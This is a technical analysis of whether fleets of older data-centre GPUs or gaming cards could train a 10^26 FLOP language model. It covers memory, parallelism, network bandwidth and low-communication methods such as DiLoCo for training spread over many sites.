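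The standard way to save memory is to discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass. If the chips keep only the input to each layer, the 660 GB shrinks to about 13 GB, but the run takes 30% to 40% longer because it does most of the forward pass twice. Korthikanti and colleagues recompute only the attention activations, which make up about two thirds of the total in this model but take very little arithmetic to compute. This leaves about 230 GB and adds 2% to the run time at a trillion parameters.

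Even 230 GB of activations is awkward for small cards because of how developers divide a model. They usually split each layer's matrices among a small group of closely connected chips, and each group runs a different set of layers before passing its output to the next group. The first group has to keep its activations for every sequence still passing through the later groups, so adding more groups doesn't reduce the memory it needs. With the matrices split eight ways, each chip in the first group holds about 29 GB of activations.

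An A100 with 80 GB has room for the activations plus its share of the weights and optimizer state. NVIDIA ran the trillion-parameter model on 512 A100s and reached 56% utilization. That run used a single copy of the model, so it didn't have to combine gradients between copies, but a 530-billion-parameter model in eight copies on 2,240 A100s still reached 54%. A V100 with 32 GB would have about 3 GB left after the activations, and an RTX 4090 couldn't hold them.

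To save memory, owners of these cards could recompute whole layers or split each layer among 16 or 32 cards. Splitting further makes every matrix multiplication smaller and less efficient, and it adds traffic between cards. Rajbhandari and colleagues split each layer of a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers of V100s and got about 5 TFLOP/s per chip, less than 5% of peak. When they kept each split inside one server and used their own memory-saving method, a 100-billion-parameter model ran on 400 V100s at 38 TFLOP/s per chip, or 30% of peak. This report assumes the same percentage for the reference fleets, but their model is nine times larger and they use far more chips.

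Splitting the model across large groups of chips can also make the batch too large. If the A100 fleet ran one copy of the model per 512 chips, and each copy processed 512 sequences per update as in NVIDIA's test, the fleet would use about 250 million tokens per update, while Chinchilla used at most 3 million. Beyond some batch size, which depends on the model and the data, extra text per update speeds up learning less and less, so part of the fleet's computation would be wasted. Smaller batches would avoid this but leave chips idle while they wait for work from earlier chips in the pipeline.

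### Sharing and moving the optimizer

The optimizer takes up 12 of the 16 bytes, and in ordinary training every copy of the model stores an identical set of those 12. ZeRO removes the duplicates. Each copy stores and updates the optimizer's numbers for only a small share of the weights, then sends the results to the others. With hundreds of copies, the optimizer's memory per copy becomes negligible. Each copy then needs about 46 A100s, 114 V100s or 152 RTX 4090s before activations, with no more traffic than in ordinary training with several copies. Splitting the gradients the same way halves those counts, but it can add traffic if the chips accumulate gradients over several small batches before each update.

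Another option is offloading, which means moving data to the computer's main memory. Main memory is cheap, but the chip reaches it through PCIe, which on an RTX 4090 runs at about a sixteenth of the speed of the card's own memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which such transfers took up to half of the training time. The optimizer's numbers are the best data to offload, because the chip needs them only once per update, whereas it needs the weights for every batch of text. If a copy of the model were spread over 152 RTX 4090s, four to a computer, each computer would need about 290 GB of main memory for the optimizer's numbers, which is a lot for a gaming PC but ordinary for a server.

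Mixture-of-experts models make the memory problem worse. They send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights, which saves arithmetic but not memory, because all the weights must still be stored. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token. If a developer spent 10^26 FLOP on a model with 3 trillion parameters, a tenth of them active for each token, one copy would take up 48 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. That would fill 600 A100s, 1,500 V100s or 2,000 RTX 4090s. Hoffmann and colleagues mention evidence that the savings from this design diminish in very large models, but it came from experiments with a fixed amount of text, and they thought it might understate the benefit. A developer with small cards has a reason to prefer an ordinary dense model, though it gives up some quality per FLOP.

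### Speed of memory

Memory can also be too slow. Multiplying large matrices doesn't depend much on memory speed, because the chip loads a block of numbers once and uses each number many times. Other steps, such as rescaling the values between layers or updating the weights, use each number only once or twice, so memory speed limits them however fast the chip's matrix circuits are.

Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, tested NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with 128 GB of memory but a memory bandwidth of only 300 GB/s. It could hold a 7-billion-parameter model without offloading, but reached only 47% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5060 Ti, a gaming card with an eighth of the memory but a bandwidth of 448 GB/s, reached 70%. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, switching the Spark from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gave no speed-up. Slow memory explains only part of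 this, because the Spark also fell about 30% short of its advertised peak in a plain matrix multiplication.

The older chips have more memory bandwidth relative to their compute than the H100. The 80 GB A100 can read about 6.5 bytes from memory for every thousand operations at peak and the V100 about 7, compared with 3.4 for the H100. The RTX 4090 can read about 3, or 6 in BF16. If an H100 has enough memory bandwidth to train large models, the other chips do too.

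### Training on gaming cards with LLMQ

LLMQ is the best evidence that consumer GPUs can train language models efficiently despite their small memories. Schultheis and Alistarh, of IST Austria, released this training program in December 2025 for a single computer with one or more consumer GPUs. It recomputes activations, does most matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic and stores the optimizer's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32.

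On the smallest cards it also offloads nearly everything to the computer's main memory. The card holds only two layers at a time, one in use and one moving to or from main memory. The transfers overlap with the arithmetic, so the card rarely has to wait if each batch is large enough. This lets a 7-billion-parameter model train on one 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, with 54 GB of data in main memory.

| Hardware | Model size (billion parameters) | Tokens per second | Utilization |
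|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 7 | 1,400 | 70% |
| One RTX 4090, 24 GB | 7 | 4,300 | 61% |
| One RTX 4090, 24 GB | 14 | 2,000 | 55% |
| Four RTX 4090s | 14 | 7,800 | 54% |
| Four RTX 4090s | 32 | 3,400 | 51% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the reference fleet's 30%, because they measure 8-bit work against the card's 8-bit peak and 16-bit work against its BF16 peak. The rule of thumb for training compute gives a fairer comparison. By that rule, training the 32-billion-parameter model at 3,400 tokens per second takes about 163 TFLOP/s per card, or 49% of the 330 TFLOP/s used for the reference fleet. If a large fleet could sustain that rate, the run would need 71,000 RTX 4090s instead of 117,000.

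LLMQ almost certainly couldn't train a trillion-parameter model on consumer cards, because its method depends on each layer being small. NVIDIA's trillion-parameter model has about 7.8 billion parameters in each of its 128 layers, so one layer is bigger than the whole model that LLMQ fits on a 16 GB card. Two such layers in 8 bits would take nearly 16 GB, and the 16-bit gradients for just one would take another 16 GB, which is more than a 24 GB card can hold. The developer would have to split every layer among several cards, which would have to exchange results within each layer for every batch. Four cards in one computer can do some of this through main memory, but LLMQ doesn't run across computers.

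The 8-bit arithmetic is also less certain at scale. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens and found that the 8-bit run closely tracked the 16-bit one. But they caution that low precision often works in short runs and fails in longer ones, and a 10^26 FLOP run would use 1,800 times as much text as theirs.

### What this does to the reference fleets

Memory limits don't change the estimate of 124,000 chips for a fleet of 80 GB A100s. NVIDIA has already run a model of the right size on these chips at well above 30% utilization, and 512 chips per copy of the model is a normal group size. A fleet of 40 GB A100s would have the same problem with activations as the V100s.

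A fleet of 32 GB V100s can hold the model, but with little memory to spare. If it had to recompute whole layers, the arithmetic would grow by a third and the fleet would need as many as 410,000 chips instead of 309,000. Servers with 16 connected V100s could avoid most of that increase by splitting the layers further. The 16 GB V100 is a poor candidate for a model this size. Each copy of the model would need over 900 chips unless the copies shared the optimizer.

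For the RTX 4090s, recomputation alone wouldn't raise the number of cards needed above 117,000. LLMQ recomputed whole layers in its 7- and 14-billion-parameter runs on a single card, and the card still did more than 160 TFLOP/s of useful work, compared with the 99 TFLOP/s per card assumed for the reference fleet. But a full copy of the trillion-parameter model would be spread across about 600 cards in some 150 computers, and the fleet would stay near 30% of peak speed only if those computers could exchange data fast enough.

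## Whether the network inside one site is fast enough

The chips that share a copy of the 0.91-trillion-parameter model have to exchange data throughout every step, and the copies then have to combine their gradients. Chips do no useful arithmetic while they wait for data, so slow links can keep a fleet well below 30% utilization even if it has enough chips and memory.

### Four ways to divide the work

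In data parallelism, many copies of the model train side by side. At the end of each step, an all-reduce adds up their gradients and gives every copy the total. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that each chip must receive about two numbers for every number in its share of the total.

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among a group of chips. Each chip computes only part of the layer's output, so the group has to combine the partial results before it can continue. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

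Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips its own run of consecutive layers, called a stage. A stage only has to pass its output to the next one and send gradients back, which is why *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022) recommends it for chips without fast links. The drawback is idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first text reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. With p stages and a batch cut into m slices, chips are idle for

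(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

of the time. With 16 stages and 16 slices, that is 48%. Narayanan and colleagues reduce it by interleaving, in which each group of chips takes several short runs of layers instead of one long one. If every slice passes through the pipeline four times, m counts four times over, and so does the pipeline traffic.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. It places different experts on different chips and sends each token's values to the chip that holds the right expert. This traffic is light, and the same message can carry a token to its next pipeline stage.

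Developers combine these methods. The table shows how much data each method would move in one step of 10 million tokens if 124,000 A100s held 242 copies of the model, with 512 chips per copy. The model's layers have the same shape as those in NVIDIA's trillion-parameter test model.

| Method | How it divides the work | Numbers moved per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Each layer among 8 chips | 1,800 trillion |
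| Data | The batch among 242 copies | 440 trillion |
| Pipeline | 128 layers among 64 stages | 32 trillion |

Tensor parallelism requires by far the most communication, so developers usually keep it inside a server, where the links are fastest, and use the other methods between servers. Narayanan and colleagues found that a bad combination of methods could halve training speed even on a fast network.

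### Links within and between servers

A standard data-centre server holds eight chips joined by NVLink and connects to other servers over InfiniBand, a fast type of network. Gaming cards have only PCIe inside the computer and normally use Ethernet between computers. Speeds in the table are per chip and count both directions.

| Server | Within the server (GB/s) | Between servers (GB/s) | Between servers, per TFLOP/s of peak speed |
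|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 12.5 | 0.10 |
| A100 | 600 | 50 | 0.16 |
| H100 | 900 | 100 | 0.10 |
| RTX 4090, 10 Gbit/s Ethernet | 64 | 2.5 | 0.008 |

Manufacturers usually rate network equipment in gigabits per second in one direction. By this measure, an A100 has 200 Gbit/s between servers, an H100 has 400 and a V100 has 50. The 10 Gbit/s figure for the RTX 4090 is generous, since many gaming computers have only 1 or 2.5. Owners could install faster network cards, because a PCIe 4.0 slot can carry about 256 Gbit/s each way.

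Relative to its computing speed (last column), the V100 has as much network bandwidth as the H100, and the A100 has more than either. The RTX 4090 on Ethernet is worse than all three by a factor of at least 13.

### Exchanging gradients

The size of a step matters because the copies exchange gradients once per step. A larger batch means fewer exchanges, but its benefit runs out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula in which one step on b tokens reduces the loss by

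ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

When b equals b_noise, a step makes half the maximum possible progress. If GPT-3's batch of about 4 million tokens was near this point and the best batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, the best batch at 10^26 FLOP is 11 million tokens. DeepSeek's researchers found that the best batch size grows at closer to the cube root of compute, in which case it would be about 28 million tokens.

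At 10 million tokens per step, the 0.91-trillion-parameter model takes 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP per step, and each reference fleet computes that in about 4.7 seconds at 30% utilization. The whole run has about 1.8 million steps.

If a copy of the model is spread over 183 A100s, the fewest that can hold it, each chip stores about 5 billion weights. The 16-bit gradients for those weights total 10 GB, so each chip receives about 20 GB during the all-reduce. This takes 0.8 seconds at 25 GB/s in each direction. With a copy spread over 609 RTX 4090s, each card receives only 6 GB, but this takes about 5 seconds over 10 Gbit/s Ethernet.

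| Chip | Chips per copy | Data received per chip (GB) | Link, each way (Gbit/s) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 183 | 20 | 400 | 0.4 |
| A100, 80 GB | 183 | 20 | 200 | 0.8 |
| V100, 32 GB | 457 | 8 | 50 | 1.3 |
| RTX 4090 | 609 | 6 | 10 | 4.8 |

The A100s can easily fit the exchange into a 4.7-second step. For the RTX 4090s, 1.8 million exchanges of 4.8 seconds would take about 100 days alone. Adding cards as extra copies wouldn't help, because each card would still receive the same 6 GB. On ordinary 1 Gbit/s Ethernet, one exchange would take 48 seconds.

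### Traffic inside a model copy

Exchanging gradients is easier than splitting a layer across chips. In a model of this size, one layer has about 7.1 billion weights and takes about 43 billion FLOP per token. If eight A100s share the layer, each needs about 17 microseconds per token for the arithmetic at peak speed. Each chip also receives about 360 KB per token in four all-reduces, which takes 1.2 microseconds over NVLink but 14 over the network, nearly as long as the arithmetic. Eight RTX 4090s need 16 microseconds for the arithmetic and 11 for the exchange over PCIe, or almost 290 for the exchange over 10 Gbit/s Ethernet.

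So it looks best to keep each layer inside one server and pipeline between servers, but a large fleet then has too few sequences to keep its pipelines full. A step of 10 million tokens contains about 4,900 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is one sequence for every 8 H100s, 25 A100s or 63 V100s, and a sequence can be in only one pipeline stage at a time. With 512 A100s per copy of the model and eight per layer, a copy has 64 stages and only 20 sequences to fill them, so its chips would be idle 76% of the time. This is the main reason many slow chips are harder to use than a few fast ones with the same combined speed.

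Spreading each layer over several servers solves this by reducing the number of stages. Each server first combines the results of its own chips, and each chip then exchanges only its share of the total with its counterparts in the other servers. For A100s, this cuts the network traffic per token from 360 KB to about 40 KB.

The table estimates the time for a full step on each fleet, with 512 chips per copy. It assumes that arithmetic runs at 80% of peak, slightly below the 84% that *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports for plain matrix multiplication on a standard A100 server. It also assumes that RTX 4090s are installed four to a computer and that chips never compute and communicate at the same time. It uses interleaving where that helps.

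| | A100 | V100 | RTX 4090, 10 Gbit/s per card | RTX 4090, 100 Gbit/s per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing each layer | 32 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Arithmetic (seconds) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Traffic inside the copy (seconds) | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Idle time in the pipeline (seconds) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18.7 | 3.5 |
| Gradient exchange (seconds) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Whole step (seconds) | 3.5 | 6.4 | 27.5 | 8.7 |
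| Utilization | 41% | 22% | 5% | 16% |
| Days to 10^26 FLOP | 73 | 135 | 580 | 180 |

These rough figures are somewhat pessimistic because good software overlaps much of the traffic with the arithmetic. If the overlap inside each copy were perfect, the V100 step would fall to about 4.2 seconds, or 33% utilization. Larger batches would also help. At 28 million tokens per step, the V100s would finish in about 107 days and the RTX 4090s on 10 Gbit/s Ethernet in about eight months, as long as the model still learned as much from each token.

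### The data-movement model

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied how large a three-month training run could get before moving data, rather than doing arithmetic, limited its speed. Their program works out the model's size and shape for a given amount of compute, then searches for the fastest combination of the four kinds of parallelism. Epoch AI later turned the program into the simulator behind the GTX 580 result.

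The core of the argument is about the size of the matrix block that each server handles. Suppose a server holds a block d numbers wide and d numbers high from each of a layer's two large matrices. For every token it does 6d² multiply-and-add pairs and receives 8d numbers from other servers. Arithmetic grows with the area of the block and traffic only with its edge, so large blocks keep the chips busy and small ones leave them waiting. The two take equal time when

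d = 4C / 3B

where C is the number of multiply-and-add pairs the server can do per second and B is the number of values its network can deliver per second. This gives a width of about 16,700 for a server of eight A100s, 26,400 for H100s and 26,700 for V100s. H100s need larger blocks than A100s because they are about three times as fast but their links are only twice as fast.

The matrices in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP are still large enough to split into blocks of this size. One of the large matrices in a trillion-parameter model measures about 25,600 by 102,400, which is enough for nine A100 servers per layer but fewer than four V100 servers. The V100 plan in the table above uses eight servers per layer, which is partly why its traffic is so heavy. For four RTX 4090s in a computer with 10 Gbit/s per card, the formula gives a block width of about 350,000, larger than the whole matrix.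 With 100 Gbit/s per card, it gives 35,000.

Each chip's block of a matrix gets smaller as runs get bigger. A run with a hundred times the compute needs a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same three months, but its model has only ten times as many parameters and its best batch is only about twice as large. The run therefore has nearly five times as many steps, so each step has to finish in about a fifth of the time, with far more chips sharing each matrix. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the limit as the point where utilization drops below 80% of what one chip of that type can sustain alone.

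| Chip | Limit for a dense model (FLOP) | Limit for a mixture-of-experts model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |

On these figures, 10^26 FLOP is at least 20 times below the limit for V100s and 300 times below it for A100s. Above the limit, utilization declines, but the run remains possible until around 2 × 10^31 FLOP, when each step would have to be shorter than the unavoidable delays in sending messages and starting calculations.

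The limits are very sensitive to the network. In the simplified version of the model, the limit is proportional to the fourth power of the block width, so halving the speed of the links between servers divides it by 16. For V100s, that would lower the limit from 3 × 10^27 to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, only twice the threshold. The batch size matters even more. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph replaced their rule for batch size with DeepSeek's, the H100 limit rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

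Several of their assumptions favour the old chips. They ignore hardware failures, network congestion and most of the work of attention. They assume that no chip has to recompute activations, which is doubtful for the 32 GB V100. They also let a chip process a few hundred tokens at a time, which divides one sequence among several pipeline slices, whereas ordinary software passes whole sequences through the pipeline. They acknowledge that very small slices would add traffic in attention and that their results err on the optimistic side. This probably accounts for much of the gap between their V100 result and the 22% in the table above.

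### The 2012 gaming card

The simulated 10^26 FLOP run on about 16 million GTX 580s looks like strong evidence that old hardware could do such a run. Erdil and Besiroglu price the cards at around $300 each, or about $5 billion in total. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* puts this at roughly ten times the cost of modern hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu compare it with the roughly $400 million that GPT-4's A100s would have cost, but GPT-4 probably took only about a fifth as much compute as the simulated run.

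The result doesn't account for breakdowns and depends on guesses about the card: a 5-microsecond delay on every link, 22.5 microseconds to start a matrix multiplication and a sustained speed of 85% of peak. The price excludes the computers, the network and the power supply. The simulated plan has 1,024 copies of the model, so each copy gets about 10,800 tokens per step, or about five sequences for 32 pipeline stages. With whole sequences and no interleaving, the cards would be idle 86% of the time.

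It is also a poor guide to modern gaming cards, because what matters is how fast a chip's links are compared with its arithmetic. The simulator gives each GTX 580 a 1 GB/s link to other computers, but the card does only 1.6 TFLOP/s. Relative to its speed, and allowing for the 32-bit numbers it uses, it can exchange about twice as many numbers as an A100, three times as many as a V100 and 40 times as many as an RTX 4090 on 10 Gbit/s Ethernet. To match this, an RTX 4090 would need more than 400 Gbit/s each way, which is more than its PCIe slot can carry.

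### Clusters that people have built

Measured results cover far smaller fleets. Narayanan and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model at 52% of peak on 3,072 A100s, a fortieth of the A100 reference fleet. This is strong evidence that the A100 can handle the traffic inside each copy of the model. Their data-parallel traffic used about 13 TB/s across the middle of the network, and they warn that slower links between servers would hinder scaling.

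In 2021, before it was training large language models, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek designed Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 A100s with a much smaller network than usual (An et al.). It uses the PCIe version of the chip and has one 200 Gbit/s network card for every eight chips, where a standard server has about one per chip. DeepSeek later added NVLink, but only between pairs of chips. The network needs 122 switches, compared with 1,320 for a standard network of the same size. The cluster reaches about 80% of a standard cluster's performance at half the cost.

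DeepSeek had to write its own communication software to make this work. NVIDIA's library reached only 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s between servers, partly because the servers' CPUs limited direct transfers between chips and network cards. DeepSeek's software copies the gradients from a server's eight chips into main memory, adds them up on the CPU, and sends only the sum over the network. It reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s, and over 10 GB/s with the NVLink pairs.

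DeepSeek trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 chips and then on 512, and the time per step fell from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. An and colleagues report this as 91% parallel efficiency, but their step times give 82%. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the 512 chips ran at about 42% of peak, well above the reference fleets' 30%. A 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model had 93% efficiency at 320 chips but only 76% at 640.

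These results don't carry over to a model with a trillion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model fits on a few chips, so DeepSeek could assign the eight chips in each server to eight different copies of the model and send little except gradients and pipeline traffic. A much larger model would have to divide each layer among many chips, and Fire-Flyer has fast links only between pairs of chips. DeepSeek's next design goes back to one network card per chip because mixture-of-experts training needs it.

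A fleet of 124,000 A100s would also need a larger network design than any of these. A standard three-layer network built from the 40-port switches that Fire-Flyer uses can connect at most 16,000 ports. The same design with newer 128-port switches could connect more than 500,000, so the owner of old chips would probably have to buy new switches.

The largest documented run on gaming cards is much smaller still, at about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or a six-thousandth of the threshold. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens with RTX 5090s, using 24 cards for the first phase and 96 for the second. By the same rule of thumb, the cards averaged about half of their 16-bit peak, much like a single RTX 4090 running LLMQ. Each card processed about 20% fewer tokens per second in the second phase than in the first, perhaps because of the network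 or because the team divided the work differently among 96 cards. The run hardly tests the traffic inside a copy of the model, because a model this small needs only a card or two per copy.

*Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It tests a method that updates one block of a model's weights at a time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the method cut training costs to about 33% of those of ordinary training on A100-class clusters and to about 2.6% on RTX 4090 clusters. Ordinary training therefore seems to have been much less efficient on the gaming cards. But LLMQ trains a model of the same size on one RTX 4090 at 61% utilization, so the comparison may reflect unsuitable software as much as the cards' limits.

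### What the network does to each fleet

The network is fast enough for the fleet of 124,000 A100s, provided that each chip has its own 200 Gbit/s link. The fleet should reach 30% utilization with some margin, and the main uncertainty is whether a network 40 times larger than the one NVIDIA tested would perform as well. A fleet of A100s with Fire-Flyer's lower-bandwidth network would need more links to train a model this large.

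The fleet of 309,000 V100s would probably need 90 to 135 days instead of 100, or longer if it also had to recompute whole layers to save memory. Adding V100s would help only a little at this batch size, because each one would have even less text to work on. A V100 fleet whose servers have half the standard network speed could take much longer.

The fleet of 117,000 RTX 4090s would be too slow on ordinary Ethernet, taking about 19 months. With 100 Gbit/s per card, the run would take about six months, or perhaps four if the traffic inside each copy of the model overlapped well with the arithmetic, but that network would make the fleet a data centre built from gaming cards. Low-communication training, in which the copies exchange updates only occasionally, would remove most of the gradient exchange but not the traffic inside each copy, which causes most of the delay.

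## Whether the fleet can be spread over many sites

Few owners of old chips have 100,000 in one building. Universities, small companies and individuals own many of them in small lots, and gaming cards are in homes all over the world. Using them together would require linking them over long distances, usually through the ordinary internet.

Plain synchronization, in which computers exchange a full set of gradients for every update, is too slow over home internet connections. A home connection typically uploads at about 60 Mbit/s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 updates to train. At home upload speeds, each exchange of its gradients in 32-bit format would take about 8 days, and the whole run about 5,000 years. The 0.91-trillion-parameter model would need 1.8 million exchanges,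 which would take about 28,000 years even with 16-bit gradients.

### Sites joined by their own fibre

The problem is much smaller for a single owner with a few large sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training, and uses "decentralised" only for runs in which many contributors supply the chips and no central body coordinates them. Several AI companies already do distributed training, including OpenAI, which trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre.

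Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run on 23 sites linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The sites combine their gradients after every step, as copies of the model do inside one building. A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to cross the network, a small fraction of the 5-second step. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so neighbouring sites need a connection of 6 million Gbit/s. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

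The reference model is about 80 times smaller. By the same method, sites would need about 70,000 Gbit/s between them to keep each exchange under 5% of a 4.7-second step. Two fibre pairs can carry that, according to Epoch AI's figures. Someone with 124,000 A100s in four or five large buildings could therefore train in the ordinary way, if they could lay or lease the fibre. Fibre links like these don't help if the chips are in thousands of different places.

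### Synchronizing less often

Low-communication training starts from the observation that copies of a model don't have to agree after every step. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "Distributed Low-Communication", which Google researchers published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own text for H ordinary steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
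3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. They treat the average as if it were a gradient and use it to update the starting weights. This is the outer step, and every site continues from the result.

With M sites, the outer step is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

where θ_m is the set of weights at site m after its inner steps. OuterOpt is usually gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier outer steps. Momentum gives a much better model than simply averaging the weights.

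Here, a site is any group of chips that trains as one between outer steps. It could be the chips running a single copy of the model, or a data centre running a hundred copies that combine their gradients at every step over a fast network.

Exchanging data only once every H steps cuts the traffic between sites by a factor of H. The 2023 DiLoCo experiments raised H to 500 with only a small loss of quality. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) uses simulation to estimate the bandwidth a 671-billion-parameter model would need for its chips to spend half their time computing. Ordinary training needed 324 Gbit/s, while DiLoCo needed 4.3 Gbit/s with H = 100 and 1.7 Gbit/s with H = 300. A small data centre could manage 1.7 Gbit/s, but that is still 28 times the upload speed of a typical home.

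DiLoCo also sends everything at once and leaves the chips idle during the transfer. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes each fragment at a different step, which spreads the traffic evenly. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. Epoch AI estimates that this, together with sending 4-bit numbers, cuts bandwidth to about a hundredth of what ordinary training needs.

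### Sending smaller updates

Sites can also shrink each update by sending each number in fewer bits (quantization) or sending only the largest numbers (sparsification). Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that, for a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates gave a loss only 0.09% higher than 16-bit updates. With 2 bits the loss rose by 32%, and with 1 bit by 83%.

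Error feedback makes stronger compression possible. Each site keeps a running record of what compression left out of its updates and adds it to the next update before compressing again. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction therefore builds up until it is large enough to send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this for a 72-billion-parameter model, with the record decaying by 5% each round.

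Their method splits the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Two-bit values worked here although they failed in the Google test. Error feedback probably explains much of the difference, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

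At that rate of compression, an update to the 0.91-trillion-parameter model would take about 25 GB. The reference fleets would finish 30 inner steps in about 140 seconds, so a site would have to upload at 1.4 Gbit/s to keep up. Downloading is harder, because the sites send different changes, so each has to fetch every other site's update separately. With 8 sites, each would need to download at about 10 Gbit/s, which is what Epoch AI assumes for a business connection. With 100 sites, each would need 140 Gbit/s. More inner steps per round would reduce the required bandwidth in proportion, but would make the model somewhat worse.

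### Splitting one copy among many computers

In DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model. For the reference model, that takes at least 183 A100s, 457 V100s or 609 RTX 4090s, connected by fast links. A university with a cluster could run a site, but someone with one gaming computer could not.

Pipeline parallelism over the internet can get around this, because each computer holds only a few layers. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) showed that the method gets easier as models grow, since widening a layer adds more arithmetic than traffic. In its Protocol Models, Pluralis Research, a company that builds this kind of software, confines the activations to a small set of directions, which cuts traffic between computers by a factor of up to 100.

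The reference model's activations are 25,600 numbers wide, so a computer has to upload about 100 KB per token, 51 KB of activations in the forward pass and 51 KB of gradients in the backward pass. A computer with four RTX 4090s that holds one of the 128 layers and keeps the optimizer state in main memory would process roughly 9,200 tokens per second at 30% utilization and upload 7.5 Gbit/s. Compressing the uploads 100-fold would reduce this to 75 Mbit/s, only slightly more than a typical home connection offers.

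The batch size is a bigger obstacle. Every sequence has to pass through 128 computers and back, and if each hop takes 50 milliseconds, the round trip takes about 41 seconds, including the arithmetic. To keep all its computers busy, each copy of the model has to process nearly 190 sequences at once. The fleet would have about 230 copies, so it would process about 87 million tokens at once. That is three to nine times the best batch size for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so much of the computation would do little to improve the model. Asynchronous methods, in which computers update their weights without waiting for the whole batch, might avoid some of this waste, but nobody has tried them on a model of this size.

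The best evidence on home computers comes from a much smaller model, Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis trained it in public over 40 days. The run used about 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, and a few of Pluralis's own. The software divides the model into seven stages and assigns each machine to one. Separate programs, which don't need a GPU, send each batch through one machine per stage, giving more work to faster machines and skipping any that fail. Machines that hold the same stage average a small fraction of their weights in the background, so no machine has to wait.

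The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that the pooled chips could do. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that is a utilization of about 22%, if Pluralis rated the chips at their peak 16-bit speed. The same team got more tokens per trillion operations from H100s in a data centre, and this run reached 63% of that figure. So gaming cards on home internet can train a small model while losing only about a third of the efficiency. If the same utilization held for a model 100 times larger, which the batch size makes unlikely, the RTX 4090 fleet would need about 160,000 cards instead of 117,000.

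### Mixed chips and missing sites

Sites in a scattered fleet also run at different speeds, and in ordinary DiLoCo the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones after every round. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this wait by letting each site train at its own pace. Each site sends fragments of its weights to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. Once a minimum number of sites has reported, the syncer allows a short grace period for others, merges what it has and sends the result back. Sites that processed more text count for more in the merge.

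When a site drops out, the others keep training. If it returns after a short break, it catches up through the normal exchange of fragments. After a longer break, it copies the current state from a healthy site.

Douillard and colleagues tested this on eight groups of chips from two types of TPU, Google's own AI chip. The slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation in speed. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when the syncer waited for all eight groups, and 100% of the time when it waited for a minimum of one group plus a grace period. The model was about as good in both cases, but clearly worse without the grace period. A V100 is 60% slower than an A100, a much wider gap than this test covered. However, in experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that their own system coped with a tenfold difference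 in speed between machines.

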